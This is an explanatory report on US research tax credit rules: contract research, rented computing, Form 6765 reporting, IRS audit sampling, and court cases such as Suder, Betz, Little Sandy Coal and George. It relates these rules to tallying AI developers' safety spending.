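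For example, a client that pays a contractor $300,000 regardless of the outcome can count 65% of it, or $195,000. If $100,000 of the price depends on success, the client can count 65% of the other $200,000, or $130,000. A client that pays in advance counts the money in the year the contractor does the work. OpenAI's 2023 promise had no comparable rule about timing.

The flat 65% saves the IRS from examining the contractor's costs, but it isn't very accurate. In one of the regulation's examples, scaled up to a price of $300,000, the contractor spends $90,000 on labour, $20,000 on supplies and $90,000 on depreciation and overheads, and keeps $100,000 as its fee. The client counts 65% of the price, or $195,000. If it had done the same work itself at the same cost, it could have counted at most the $110,000 for labour and supplies.

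The contractor may also want to claim the credit, so Congress excluded research to the extent that someone else funds it. Under the Treasury's regulation, the tests for funded research are whether the contractor keeps substantial rights in the results and whether its payment depends on success. The table combines these rules with the rules for clients, assuming that the client has a right to use the results and the work otherwise qualifies.

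| Terms of the contract | What the client can count | What the contractor can count |
|---|---|---|
| Payment regardless of success; contractor keeps no substantial rights | 65% of the payment | Nothing |
| Payment regardless of success; contractor keeps substantial rights | 65% of the payment | Research expenses above the payment |
| Payment only for success; contractor keeps substantial rights | Nothing | All its research expenses |
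| Payment only for success; contractor keeps no substantial rights | Nothing | Nothing |

In June 2026 the Tax Court applied the contractor's side of these rules in *Smith v. Commissioner*. The partners of Adrian Smith + Gordon Gill Architecture had claimed credits for 48 building projects between 2008 and 2010. By the trial, the IRS had accepted that the projects passed the four-part test, so the only dispute was over who had funded them. The two sides agreed to try six sample projects.

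The architects said their payments depended on success because clients had to approve each phase of the work. They compared their contracts with those in *Fairchild* (1995), where an appeals court had found that payment did depend on success. The *Fairchild* contracts contained 1,000 pages of detailed specifications that the contractor had to meet to get paid, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Denies Taxpayers' Regulatory Challenge*. The architects' contracts had no comparable specifications. As KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026) explains, the Tax Court held that payment for monthly progress or a completed phase isn't payment for successful research, so the architects hadn't taken the financial risk of failure on any of the six projects.

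Two of the six contracts made all project data the client's "absolute property" and required the architects to get written permission before using it elsewhere, so the architects could claim nothing for those projects. Under the other four, they had kept copyrights or licences. According to Grant Thornton's *Tax Court revisits funded research rules in design credit dispute*, the court relied on *Lockheed Martin* (2000), where an appeals court held that even a non-exclusive right to use the results is substantial.

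For those four projects, the architects can count only the research expenses that exceed what the client paid them. If a project had $1.2 million of research expenses and the client paid $1 million, they could count $200,000. A firm whose fees cover its research costs would get nothing. The court did not calculate any credit, and the architects still have to prove that they spent more than they received.

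They had also asked the court to throw out the regulation on funded research, citing *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to government agencies. The court kept the regulation, partly because earlier courts had upheld it and partly because it was clear and long-standing.

These rules would help anyone adding up safety spending across several organisations. OpenAI could count its $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project as safety spending, and the researchers who received the money could also count the work it funded. If recipients had to subtract the funding they received, as the architects do, the total would include the money only once.

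### Computers that a company buys

All three AI developers in Epoch AI's figures spent more on computing for research and development than on staff. Congress wrote the research credit when computers were a much smaller part of most research budgets, and the credit's rules for computers now look odd.

A company generally can't count the price of a computer, because supplies don't include equipment that it depreciates over several years. Meta may have found a way round this. It tells the IRS that its AI data centres are pilot models and claims the chips in them as research supplies, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Dina (2026), in *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments*. The credit cut Meta's taxes by $700 million in 2023, $2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025. Those totals cover all of its research, so the data centres' share can't be worked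 out from them, but Meta began claiming the credit for data centres around 2024.

Meta wouldn't tell the Times what made the data centres experimental. Gioino (2026) reports in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%* that, after senators asked Meta to justify the claims, it said the facilities require real experimentation. Meta is more cautious in its accounts, where it lists research credits first among its tax uncertainties. It has set aside $18.74 billion for tax positions that the IRS might challenge, up from $12.9 billion two years earlier.

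Designing a new kind of data centre can involve experiments, but it is harder to see why every chip inside should count. Since at least 2005, the IRS has told its examiners to check whether a "prototype" or any of its parts is depreciable, whatever the company calls it. Meta can point to *George*, where the court let a chicken producer count all the feed for its pilot models, but chickens eat their feed within weeks, while a chip can work for years. The IRS could also use *Union Carbide* to argue that Meta would have bought most of the chips anyway to run its business.

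### Computers that a company rents

A company that rents a computer for qualified research can count the rent if someone else owns and operates the computer, it is located off the company's premises, and the company is not its "primary user". The last condition is the hardest for AI developers to meet, because they often reserve large numbers of chips for themselves.

The rule dates from the mainframe era. In 1981 Congress let companies count rent on any personal property used in research. In 1986 it limited this to computers, which were large and expensive, because it wanted to help small businesses that couldn't afford their own. The Treasury added the three conditions in 1989. Many users then shared one central machine through separate terminals, so it was fairly easy to tell which machine a company was renting and who else was using it.

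Neither Congress nor the Treasury has updated the rule for cloud computing, according to *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, an article by KPMG advisers in The Tax Adviser. The regulation doesn't define "computer" or "primary". If "primary" means more than half of the use, a company that rents computing power on demand would need to know which servers handled its work and how much other customers used them. Usually only the cloud provider could supply that information.

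In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise the rule. Andrew Leahey, a law professor at Drexel University, supports the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). He argues that AI researchers may need reserved computers for security and performance, and that being a data centre's only customer doesn't make a company its owner. Although the credit is meant to encourage research, the present rule may let a developer count the rent on a machine it shares with many others, but not if it reserves the same machine for the same experiment.

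The Treasury had a reason for the restriction. Without it, a company could move its own computers to another building, put them under a friendly firm's name, rent them back and claim the rent, even though the cost of the equipment itself doesn't count. Leahey accepts this and proposes, as a compromise, that the Treasury presume a company is buying a service if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment on its own site and bears the risks of ownership. The IRS could overturn the presumption by showing, for example, that the customer would bear the loss if the chips fell in value.

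His proposal deals well with sham rentals, but there are two other objections to the change. First, Congress kept the allowance for computer rental to help small businesses, and OpenAI is not a small business. Second, the change could be expensive. Suppose a developer rented all its research computing, spent $4.1 billion on it in a year (Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025), and all of that spending qualified. The developer's credit under the simplified method would rise by $287 million if it had spent the same amount in each of the previous three years, and by up to $574 million if it had rented no research computing in those years. Some of that money would pay for computing the developer would have rented anyway.

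Under Leahey's test, an examiner would also have to find out what the computers were used for. A developer can use the same reserved chips to run an experiment in the morning and answer paying customers' questions in the afternoon. The provider's bill may show only how many chips the developer reserved and for how long, so the examiner would need the developer's records of which jobs it ran.

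## How does the IRS examine a claim?

An examiner can ask an AI developer which jobs it ran on its rented chips only after the IRS has selected the developer's claim for examination. When the IRS makes that selection, it knows little about the research beyond what the company reported on Form 6765, the form companies file with their tax returns to claim the credit.

### The return

A company reports its total for each of the four kinds of QREs on Form 6765 and uses these totals to calculate the credit. The IRS instructions also require the company to state how many business components the expenses relate to, how much of the wages went to corporate officers and whether it has counted any new category of expense. The figure for officers could help an examiner notice a claim like the Moores', which included a company president's pay.

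The question about new categories protects the base amount. A company that starts counting a kind of expense it used to leave out must also add that kind of expense to its base years. The company in the first worked example could raise its credit from $8.4 million to $9.8 million by deciding that engineers who cost $10 million a year had been doing research. If it also adds them to the three earlier years, its base amount rises from $40 million to $45 million and its credit is only $9.1 million. The rule halves the immediate gain from relabelling if the company follows it or an examiner notices that it hasn't.

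The IRS has used software for several years to look for unusual patterns in tax returns, and Roberson and colleagues expect it to use the same methods on Form 6765. It might flag a company whose credit jumps while its revenue and headcount stay the same, or an established business that claims the credit for the first time without any apparent change in its products. An unusual figure doesn't show that a claim is wrong, since a fast-growing AI developer could easily have an unusual ratio of research to revenue.

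### Section G

For tax years beginning after 2025, most claimants must also complete Section G of the form, which breaks down their QREs by business component. For each component it lists, a company gives a name or code, identifies the type (such as product, process or software), and reports the four kinds of expense. It must also divide the wages among doing research, directly supervising it and directly supporting it.

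The company lists its components from largest to smallest until it has covered at least 80% of its QREs or listed 50 components, and it reports the rest as a single total. Because of the limit of 50, the list may cover only a small share of spending at a company with many small projects. If the company had $100 million of QREs spread evenly over 2,000 components, the 50 it listed would account for only $2.5 million. The IRS will therefore learn most about claims that consist of a few large projects.

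A small business that takes the credit against payroll tax can skip Section G. A company claiming the credit on an original return can also skip it if its QREs are no more than $1.5 million and its gross receipts averaged no more than $50 million over the previous three years.

The IRS published its first draft of the new form in September 2023. It had planned to make Section G compulsory for 2025, but in October 2025 the IRS (2025) postponed this by a year and extended the comment period. Crowe's *Onerous R&D Tax Reporting Requirements Delayed* attributes the delay to several unresolved questions, including what counts as a new category of expense.

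Tax advisers object mainly to the work involved. According to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Mulling Tweak to Panned R&D Tax Credit Form Requirement* (2026), critics say some companies would have to track spending on hundreds or even thousands of components. In Bloomberg Government's *IRS R&D Credit Form Needs Better Fit With Taxpayer Expectations* (2026), Travis Riley and Josh Harbin of the accounting firm Baker Tilly complain that companies don't normally separate wages for doing research from wages for supervising or supporting it. They suspect the IRS wanted this split because of the Tax Court's 2021 decision in *Little Sandy Coal*, which left supervision and support out of the experimentation fraction. The appeals court rejected that part of the decision in 2023, so the split may now be of little use to an examiner.

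In guidance it has since updated, the accounting firm Plante Moran (2024) notes that many supplies and contracts serve several components, so a company may need a defensible way to divide the cost. It also warns that component names could reveal trade secrets.

These advisers work for the companies that have to fill in the form. Their objection to the wage split is stronger than their objection to listing components. A company can have a valid claim without ever having recorded the split. But the law already requires a company to show that each component passes the four-part test, so one that can't list its components has a problem with its claim as well as with the form.

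The IRS has some sympathy with the critics. In March 2026 its senior adviser David Hudson said that it was still evaluating Section G and might change it to reduce the burden. He also wondered whether companies without the right records would "cobble the information together" in a way that didn't help the IRS. But *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study* (Hehle, 2026) confirmed in November that the requirement still applies to returns for the 2026 tax year, which companies will file in 2027. Plante Moran has seen no sign of another delay.

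A developer that announces one percentage for safety, as OpenAI did, gives outsiders no comparable list of projects to check.

### What a refund claim must contain

A company can also claim the credit late by amending an old return and asking for a refund. It generally has three years from filing the original return or two years from paying the tax, whichever ends later. The IRS has long treated these claims with suspicion. The IRS's *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide* (2008) says that companies often filed them near the end of an audit, so examiners had to take time away from other issues. Some companies did this to offset the extra tax they expected to owe after the audit.

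In 2021 the IRS began to demand more detail, in response to what it saw as an increase in fraudulent refund claims. For a claim postmarked after June 18, 2024, a company must:

- identify every business component the claim relates to;
- identify all the research activities for each component;
- give its total qualified wages, supplies and contract research expenses for the year.

The latest instructions for Form 6765 also require a company filing for a refund to state, for each component, what information it was trying to discover. A company claiming the credit on an original return doesn't have to do this. The instructions no longer refer to the IRS's 2021 memorandum on refund claims, but KPMG (2026) advises companies to keep following it because Section G isn't mandatory for years before 2026.

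If a company leaves out one of the three items, the IRS sends it a letter and gives it 45 days to supply what is missing. According to IRS guidance to its staff, the company must sign a new declaration that the added information is accurate, and a claim completed in time counts as filed on the original date. The IRS has extended this arrangement until January 10, 2027. Without it, a company that filed an incomplete claim shortly before the deadline could lose the whole refund.

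A company that claims too large a refund may also owe a penalty of 20% of the excess, under a law Congress passed in 2007. If it claims $5 million, is entitled to only $3 million and can't justify the difference, it owes $400,000.

### Studies written after the fact

Many companies support their claims with a research credit study by an outside adviser. According to the IRS's 2008 guide, the adviser usually estimates whether a claim is worthwhile, then collects accounting records and interviews staff, and finally delivers several binders of reports and spreadsheets. The guide isn't an official statement of the law, but the IRS wrote it for examiners of these claims.

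The IRS's main complaint was that the binders often explained the adviser's method at length without proving that the company had spent the money on qualified research. Some examiners had checked only the method. They needed to establish the nexus, or the link between a particular expense and a particular qualifying activity.

A company that records its costs by project usually has this link already. Many companies record costs by department instead, so an adviser has to reconstruct what each department did. Suppose a department pays $20 million in wages and a manager recalls that about 70% of its work was research. The adviser puts $14 million into the claim. If the true share was 50%, the claim is $4 million too high, which adds $560,000 to the credit at the 14% rate. The payroll records would not reveal the error, and the manager may not have worked in the department that year.

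The IRS accepts some estimates. The guide allowed examiners to accept a percentage if the company had adequate support for it, but not if it was arbitrary. The Tax Court has ruled similarly, for example in *Eustace* (2001), where it refused to estimate the qualifying salaries itself.

Advisers may also have a financial interest in a large claim. The guide warned examiners about contingency fees, which depend on the size of the final credit. Some agreements let the adviser decide whether the company could settle with the IRS, so the company might be unable to accept a reasonable compromise.

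AI has made it cheaper to write the descriptions in these binders. Roberson and colleagues report that IRS staff are increasingly sceptical of generic AI-written summaries. The staff look for the same wording in descriptions of different projects, accounts that don't match the company's technical records, and documents that seem to date from long after the work. The IRS hasn't published a policy on the use of AI for research claims, and it holds AI-written material to the same standard as any other.

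An AI-written summary can be accurate if an engineer checks it against the original records. But a well-written description of experiments was never strong evidence that they took place, and it is weaker now that a company can generate hundreds of such descriptions in an afternoon. Examiners therefore have more reason to ask for test results and design files created during the research.

### Documents, interviews and engineers

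The examiner usually asks for evidence through an information document request, a written list of questions to answer and records to provide. For refund claims, the 2008 guide required examiners to begin with a standard questionnaire about how the company had prepared its claim. If the company said that the answers were in its binders, it had to point to the relevant pages. The questionnaire helped the examiner decide whether the claim had enough support to be worth auditing. If it didn't, the IRS could reject the claim at that point or send it back for the company to improve.

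The guide also recommended asking for the contract between the company and its adviser. The contract might show what records the adviser had asked for, which staff it planned to interview and how closely it intended to study the base years. If the company refused, the examiner could consider a summons. An outsider who wants to check a developer's safety spending has no power to issue a summons.

When a company supports its claim with what its staff remember, the examiner should consider whether those staff did the research themselves and how long ago. An engineer's account of tests she ran last spring deserves more weight than her director's impression of how the department spent its time six years earlier.

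IRS engineers help with the technical questions. *Aerospace industry* (2005), an IRS guide, explains how examiners can use an industry's own procedures to find out when research took place. A company developing an aircraft system normally presents an early design to the customer at a preliminary design review. At a later critical design review, the two sides decide whether the design is ready to manufacture, and after that it is essentially frozen. The engineering work up to the preliminary review generally includes qualified research. Examiners should look closely at any work the company claims from after the critical review. If neither review took place, there was probably no design work to claim.

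The dates appear in the project's master schedule, which the company wrote to manage its work, not to support a tax claim. They are hard to fake years later because the customer also attended the reviews. This kind of evidence is less useful for research that a company does entirely for itself, with no outside customer who must approve each stage.

### How sampling can reduce a claim

A company with thousands of projects may be unable to document each one in detail. With the IRS's permission, it can study a random sample and estimate the total. The rules are in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2011-42* (2011), which Roberson and colleagues misprint as 2001-42.

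Suppose a company has 2,000 projects. It selects 100 at random, works out the QREs for each and finds an average of $50,000. Multiplying by 2,000 gives $100 million, which is called the point estimate. A different 100 projects would have given a different answer, so the company also has to calculate a margin of error:

margin = 1.645 × N × S × √((1 − n/N) ÷ n)

N is the total number of projects, n is the number in the sample, and S is the standard deviation, which measures how much QREs vary from project to project. If S is $62,400, the margin is about $20 million. Subtracting it from the point estimate gives a lower limit of $80 million. A limit calculated this way exceeds the true total in about 5% of samples.

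The amount the company can claim depends on the relative precision, which is the margin divided by the point estimate. If it is 10% or less, the company can use the point estimate. If it is 15% or more, the company must use the lower limit. In between, the IRS applies a sliding scale:

amount allowed = point estimate − ((relative precision − 0.10) ÷ 0.05) × margin

The table shows what would happen if the company studied more projects and found the same average and variation each time. The credit calculation uses the simplified method with a base amount of $40 million.

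| Projects in sample | Margin | Relative precision | QREs allowed | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20.0 million | 20.0% | $80.0 million | $5.6 million |
| 200 | $13.8 million | 13.8% | $89.6 million | $6.9 million |
| 300 | $10.9 million | 10.9% | $98.0 million | $8.1 million |
| 400 | $9.2 million | 9.2% | $100.0 million | $8.4 million |

With a sample of 100, the company loses a third of its credit even if the examiner agrees with every figure in the sample. It can recover the $2.8 million by documenting another 300 projects, so the rule encourages it to collect more evidence.

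The examiner can still challenge the projects in the sample. In the sample of 100, each project represents 20, so rejecting one with $50,000 of QREs lowers the point estimate by $1 million.

The company must write down its sampling plan before it draws the sample, and keep enough information about the random numbers for someone else to retrace the selection. If it makes a fatal statistical error, it can count only the expenses it proved for the projects it studied. For the sample of 100, that is $5 million, which is less than the base amount, so the company would get no credit. The 2008 guide applied the same rule to samples a company had picked by judgement, because a projection from them could be right only by chance.

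Roberson and colleagues say that the IRS often challenges companies' samples, and that Section G has added a new difficulty. A company that uses sampling must still list its largest components, including any outside the sample, which it may never have studied. Hudson has said that companies shouldn't have to do this and that the IRS intends to change the form.

An AI developer could draw a random sample from the records of its computing jobs and use the same arithmetic to estimate how much of its computing went to safety. It would first need a rule for deciding whether a job counted as safety work.

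### Starting from the audited accounts

Some large companies can avoid much of this work. An IRS directive lets them start with the research and development costs in their audited accounts, reported under the US accounting standard ASC 730, and remove costs that don't qualify for the credit, such as research abroad. Examiners generally accept the result if the company has followed the directive.

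To use it, a company must have assets of at least $10 million and audited accounts that show its research and development expense separately, either on the income statement or in a note. The company must also use the same accounts on the tax schedule that reconciles its reported profit with its taxable income.

The directive was still in force when the IRS revised the instructions for Form 6765 in December 2025. A company that uses it enters its QREs under the directive as a single amount in Section G. If that amount is at least 80% of its total QREs, the company doesn't have to list any individual components. For example, a company with $100 million of QREs could report $85 million under the directive and the other $15 million as one total. A large company may therefore give the IRS less detail about its projects than a smaller competitor that can't use the directive.

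The arrangement is sensible if the main risk is that a company will invent expenses, since an independent auditor has already examined the accounts. It gives less protection against claims for work that counts as research in the accounts but would fail the four-part test. AI developers couldn't use a similar shortcut because their accounts don't list safety spending separately.

### Appeals and agreements

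If the examiner thinks part of a claim is wrong, she sends the company a notice of proposed adjustment, which sets out the facts and the legal argument. When a refund claim has too little support, the IRS can issue a notice disallowing it. Under the 2008 guide, examiners were supposed to record in their reports how much they would allow, what evidence they had requested and why they considered the company's method unreliable.

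The company can respond with a written protest and take the dispute to the IRS's appeals office. The guide instructed examiners to answer every protest in writing, even if only to say that the company had raised no new arguments, so that the appeals officer had both sides' reasoning on file.

A company and the examination team can try to resolve a particular disagreement more quickly through fast-track settlement, once each side has fully developed its position. Since 2025 they have been able to use it for some of the issues in an audit without including the others, and Roberson and colleagues say examiners are promoting it more actively. If the appeals process also fails, the company can ask for mediation by an appeals officer who hasn't worked on the case.

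A company can also settle some questions before it files its return. A pre-filing agreement can cover the current tax year and up to four later ones, which suits a company that makes a similar research claim every year. In mid-2025 the IRS simplified the application and listed the research credit as a suitable issue. Some large corporations can instead join the compliance assurance process, in which the IRS reviews tax positions as the companies develop them. These companies can discuss in advance what records an examiner will want and how to draw a sample.

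OpenAI's 2023 promise might have caused less confusion if the company had made this kind of agreement with an outside body. The two sides would have had to decide which computing counted and how much OpenAI would provide each year before anyone knew which answers would favour the company.

### The staff cuts of 2025

The IRS lost about 27% of its workforce in 2025 through layoffs and resignations, including about 26% of the revenue agents who conduct audits and 28% of its appeals staff. Roberson and colleagues also cite a March 2025 ProPublica report that the IRS had cut 120 of the roughly 260 engineering jobs in its Large Business and International division. Those engineers are the specialists who could judge whether a large company's work was really experimental.

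KPMG has not seen a meaningful change in the number of examinations, but it has noticed that senior engineers have left and relatively junior ones now lead more of the reviews, often with little experience of the company's industry. The firm tells companies to expect to spend more time explaining their technology. An examiner may therefore have to learn what counts as difficult in a field from the company whose claim she is checking. This is one firm's experience, but it fits the staffing figures.

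The IRS has also lost outside help with claims involving internal-use software. It used to send these to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, but stopped after the government cancelled the contracts in spring 2025. These are among the claims where examiners most need technical advice, because the software has to pass the stricter test of innovation.

Examiners seem to be using AI to make up for some of the lost staff. They have begun using it to analyse data and draft document requests and reports, according to Roberson and colleagues, who expect the requests to become more detailed as a result. Companies that appeal an adjustment now face long delays at the appeals office.

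## What evidence do the courts accept?

A company that can't settle with the IRS can take its claim to court. The judge starts by presuming that the IRS is right, so the company has to prove that it did qualified research and how much it spent. In the cases below, two companies that had designed complicated machinery for their customers got nothing, while a chicken producer won part of its claim because its feed mill had kept good records.

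### The record-keeping rule and the Cohan rule

The Treasury's regulation requires a company to keep records "in sufficiently usable form and detail" to show that its expenses are eligible. The company doesn't have to keep time sheets or any other particular document, and judges have accepted testimony as part of the proof.

Under the Cohan rule, named after a 1930 appeals court decision, a court may also estimate an expense if the evidence gives it a reasonable basis. But as Brennan explained in *Little Sandy Coal*, the shipbuilder's case, a company must prove that it did qualified research before a court may estimate what the research cost.

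If a company's test reports show that two engineers compared pump designs all spring, but nobody recorded their hours, a judge could use the Cohan rule to estimate their research wages from the dates of the reports and the engineers' testimony. A judge couldn't do this if the company had exact payroll figures but nothing to show what the engineers worked on. Even a company that has proved its research may get no estimate, because the rule rarely requires judges to make one.

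### Suder: a manager who knew his staff

Eric Suder's company, Estech Systems, designed telephone systems for small and midsize businesses. It claimed the credit for 76 projects between 2004 and 2007, and the two sides agreed to treat 12 of them as representative. In *Suder v. Comm'r* (2014), Judge Vasquez of the U.S. Tax Court found that 11 of the 12 were qualified research. He rejected the other project as cosmetic because it let users change the colours, fonts and buttons on their screens.

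Wages made up more than 95% of the claim, and that part was based on one manager's estimates. Harvey Wende, who led product development, gave each employee a percentage for every year, using a method he had learned while working with a tax consultancy, alliantgroup, on a study of earlier years. He began with the previous year's percentage and changed it if the person's job had changed. Most engineers got 100%, but he gave less to those who regularly did maintenance. If he didn't know someone's work well, he asked that person or their supervisor.

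The IRS objected that Wende had no background in tax or accounting and that the company hadn't linked its expenses to research. Vasquez accepted the percentages anyway, because Wende knew the staff and could explain how he had reached each figure. The IRS called eight former employees as witnesses, but much of their testimony supported the company.

The U.S. Tax Court relied mainly on Wende's testimony, but it also received more than 170,000 pages of exhibits. Estech had a systematic development process. Four senior managers approved the specifications before engineers began building a product, and testers kept a searchable database of bugs. When a company can produce specifications and bug reports, it is easier to believe that an engineer spent a whole year on new products.

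Vasquez found the IRS's technical expert much less persuasive and his report unreliable. The expert described many of the projects as routine, but he hadn't compared any circuit boards or code with a competitor's. He testified that he had sorted projects into routine and non-routine based on his knowledge of English.

The IRS did better on Suder's own pay. He worked 20 to 30 hours a week and received $8.7 million in 2004, and he accounted for about two-thirds of the wages the company claimed that year. Wende thought 80% of Suder's time went to research, which would have let the company count all his wages, but put down 75% to be cautious. The law allows only reasonable pay to count. The company's pay expert defended $11 million for 2004, but $8.7 million of that was for royalties, which the company had never paid him. Vasquez took out the royalties and allowed $2.4 million. At 75%, that cut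 the amount the company could count for Suder from $6.5 million to about $1.8 million.

### Betz: 19 projects, no credit

Catalytic Products International, an Illinois company, designed and supplied equipment that destroys harmful fumes from factories. It claimed a $501,531 credit for 19 projects in 2014, based on $2 million of wages and $5.7 million of supplies. Judge Nega of the U.S. Tax Court allowed none of the credit in *Mark Betz and Christine Betz v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023).

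The company didn't track its employees' time. Staff from alliantgroup, the firm that had trained Wende, visited on April 8, 2015, and interviewed three people. The next day they sent the company a spreadsheet that divided the previous year's wages among the projects, using percentages from two of the interviews. A day later they sent a draft tax form with the credit calculated.

The adviser's final study put 14 of the 19 employees at 80% or more of their time on research, so the company claimed all of their wages. Two vice presidents, one of whom ran sales, were at exactly 80%, and together they accounted for 59% of the wage claim. The adviser spread their pay evenly over all 19 projects. An even split is hard to believe because the projects varied widely in size, with one system selling for $1.1 million and another for $271,000.

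Most of the supply costs were for building equipment that customers had ordered. The company could count these costs only if the equipment consisted of pilot models built to resolve a technical uncertainty. The U.S. Tax Court held that the company hadn't proved this for any of the 19 projects. Customers often supplied the specifications, and staff sized fans and burners with standard spreadsheets or simple hand calculations. In one proposal, the company told a customer that it had experience with more than 30 units in the same industry, which doesn't help show that it was uncertain about the design.

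The company relied mainly on testimony from its director of engineering and from Mark Betz, its vice president of engineering. Judge Nega believed what they said about the equipment and how the company generally worked, but he found their testimony about particular projects at times vague, self-serving and in conflict with the documents. For five projects the company had also given up its rights to the results, so the rule on funded research excluded those projects as well.

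The case may have been harder to win because it came from Illinois. Appeals from there go to the Seventh Circuit, which had already taken a narrow view of the Cohan rule where a taxpayer should have been able to produce evidence. Four months before Nega's decision, that court had ruled against the shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal*.

### Little Sandy Coal: new ships and estimated hours

Little Sandy Coal owned a shipyard in Indiana. It claimed the credit for 11 vessels, each the first of its kind that the yard had built. The two sides agreed to try a tanker barge and a dry dock as representative of the 11. The dry dock partly submerges to lift a ship out of the water.

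An engineering technician at the yard studied the production workers' time records for the tanker and estimated that they had spent 87% of their time on features that differed from an earlier tanker's. He also testified that it was reasonable to allocate 60% of the lead engineer's time to designing and developing the 11 vessels.

Brennan held that neither estimate proved experimentation. The 87% measured how much of the work went into new parts of the ship, but the 80% test depends on how much of the research was experimentation. A welder can spend a week on a new kind of stern without experimenting if the engineers have already settled its design. He may be unsure whether a weld will hold, but that uncertainty is ordinary in building anything. A federal court in Texas had allowed another shipbuilder's claim for a fast, hard-to-detect military craft largely because the craft was so innovative.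 Brennan rejected that approach as a shortcut around the test.

The 60% had a different weakness, which was that nobody had documented how much of the lead engineer's time went to experiments. He also managed payroll, handled staff problems, dealt with clients and prepared bids. The company hadn't divided his wages among the 11 vessels, or any of the $609,276 that it claimed for managers, engineers and draftsmen, so the court couldn't calculate the 80% fraction for any one ship. Brennan said that the company was asking the judges to take its percentages on faith, and that they needed something more, such as documentation of the time spent.

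He did correct the way the Tax Court had treated the cost of building prototypes. In considering whether the tanker could pass as one, that court generously assumed that the whole $609,276 had paid for experiments on it, but it counted the $2,505,491 in production wages only in the denominator:

609,276 ÷ (609,276 + 2,505,491) = 19.6%

The tanker would have failed under that method however carefully the yard had recorded its experiments, but with good records it could have passed under Brennan's ruling.

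The company still lost, because the tests it described didn't compare designs. After building the tanker, the yard measured how much water the vessel displaced, which showed whether it could carry the cargo the customer required. The yard also partly submerged the dry dock and raised it again to check that it worked. Brennan regarded both tests as closer to quality control. He accepted that some of the earlier work might have qualified, including five revisions of the dry dock's side plate. But the company had claimed whole vessels and had too little documentation to support a smaller claim for the parts.

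### George: matching chickens to experiments

George's of Missouri belongs to one of the largest poultry businesses in the United States. It claimed about $63 million of qualified research expenses and $4.47 million of credits for 2012 to 2014, and the credits passed to its owner, Gary George. The whole claim was for feed that chickens ate during trials of drugs, vaccines, feed additives and a new breed.

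The company hadn't claimed the research credit for any of this on its original returns. It hired alliantgroup in August 2014, after most of the trials were over, and amended its returns between 2015 and 2017. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), Judge Greaves therefore asked "which came first, the research or the research credit study?" and answered separately for each trial.

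| Trial | Result | Main reason | QREs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New breed, 2014 | Passed | Breed codes identified the flocks | $398,520 |
| Parasite vaccine with an antibiotic, 2012 | Passed | Special feed recipes matched the flocks | $5,115,281 |
| The same combination, 2013 | Failed | The 2012 trial had already answered the question | $0 |
| Sporulin and Calsporin (probiotics), 2013 | Passed | Feed recipes matched the flocks | $7,280,578 |
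| Floramax (probiotic), 2012–2013 | Research passed, costs failed | Nothing identified the flocks | $0 |
| Salinomycin (anti-parasite drug), 2012 | Failed | Feed recipes showed the usual dose | $0 |
| Phytase (enzyme), 2012 | Failed | Feed recipes showed a constant dose | $0 |
| New ways to give a respiratory vaccine, 2012–2013 | Failed | No witness could say which year | $0 |
| Two-stage respiratory vaccination, 2014 | Passed in part | A dated protocol covered some flocks | $1,521,039 |
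| Lower doses of Vaxxitek (vaccine), 2012–2014 | Failed | No record of the doses or the flocks | $0 |
| Total | | | $14,315,418 |

Greaves called the breed trial the cleanest example of the scientific method in the case. The company wanted to know whether the Ross 708 breed would make better large chickens than its usual Cobb 500. It raised both on the same farm with the same feed, then sent birds to the University of Arkansas, where a specialised plant weighed each cut of meat. The company's laboratory director calculated that the new breed would earn an extra 2.1 cents a pound, or more than $4 million a year, and the company switched. Each breed had its own code in the accounts, so the flocks were easy to find. Of the experiments that passed, this one cost the least, at less than 3% of the QREs allowed.

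For the vaccine and antibiotic, the court had to infer more from the evidence. The company's nutritionist had numbered the trial's feed recipes in the 800s. Witnesses said the trial took place in the second half of 2012, on farms owned by relatives or employees of the company. The court could then match the dates of the recipes to the dates when particular flocks were on those farms.

The birds in that trial gained more weight than earlier flocks, so the company repeated the treatment in 2013, with much worse results. It argued that the failure proved it had still been uncertain, but its production manager and veterinarian had both testified that they expected the treatment to work again. Greaves held that the uncertainty must exist when the work starts, so the unexpected result couldn't make the repeat qualify. Although scientists often repeat successful experiments, a company can claim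 the credit for a repeat only if it can identify something the first experiment left unresolved.

The U.S. Tax Court couldn't conclude that the company's trial of phytase, an enzyme that helps chickens digest the phosphorus in corn, had taken place. The company said its nutritionist had varied the dose to find the most effective one, but all the relevant recipes contained 0.4 pounds per ton of feed, which was within the range the company had used since 2010. The salinomycin claim failed for much the same reason, because the company said it had tested higher doses but its recipes showed no increase.

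The claim for the Floramax trial failed because the company couldn't prove which flocks had received the probiotic. Greaves accepted that the trial was a proper experiment, with a control group, to see whether Floramax improved the birds' health. But farms gave it to the birds in their drinking water, so the feed recipes didn't identify the treated flocks. Only alliantgroup's study listed them, and the court didn't know how the firm had chosen them. The company had obviously fed the birds in the trial, but it couldn't count any of the cost of doing so. The Cohan rule didn't help because the judge had no basis for estimating how many birds were in the trial.

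The IRS also argued, citing *Little Sandy Coal*, that the company had to prove how many hours its employees had spent on the experiments. Greaves didn't require time logs. Witnesses and documents satisfied him that all the employees' work on the successful trials was part of a process of experimentation, so he could find that it passed the 80% test without an exact calculation. The two decisions can be reconciled because a judge doesn't need precise hours if nearly all the work was clearly experimental. The shipyard's managers and engineers mixed design with administration, so the experimental share of their work could have been above or below 80%.

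### What the missing base years cost

The company used the simplified method, so it also needed QREs for the three years before each claim. Its adviser estimated the figures for 2009 to 2011 by assuming that research made up 10.23% of feed costs, the average share claimed for 2012 to 2014.

Greaves rejected the estimate. He had just disallowed most of the research behind the 10.23%, and the company had little evidence of what it had done before 2012. Its board minutes mentioned improvements, such as better ventilation, in only a few words. Two specialists described trying to control a disease that stunted the birds' growth, and the judge thought this could well have been qualified research. But neither could say how many birds were involved, and one couldn't name the farms. The later trials ranged from three farm contracts to more than 100 in a year, so they provided no typical trial size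 to use instead.

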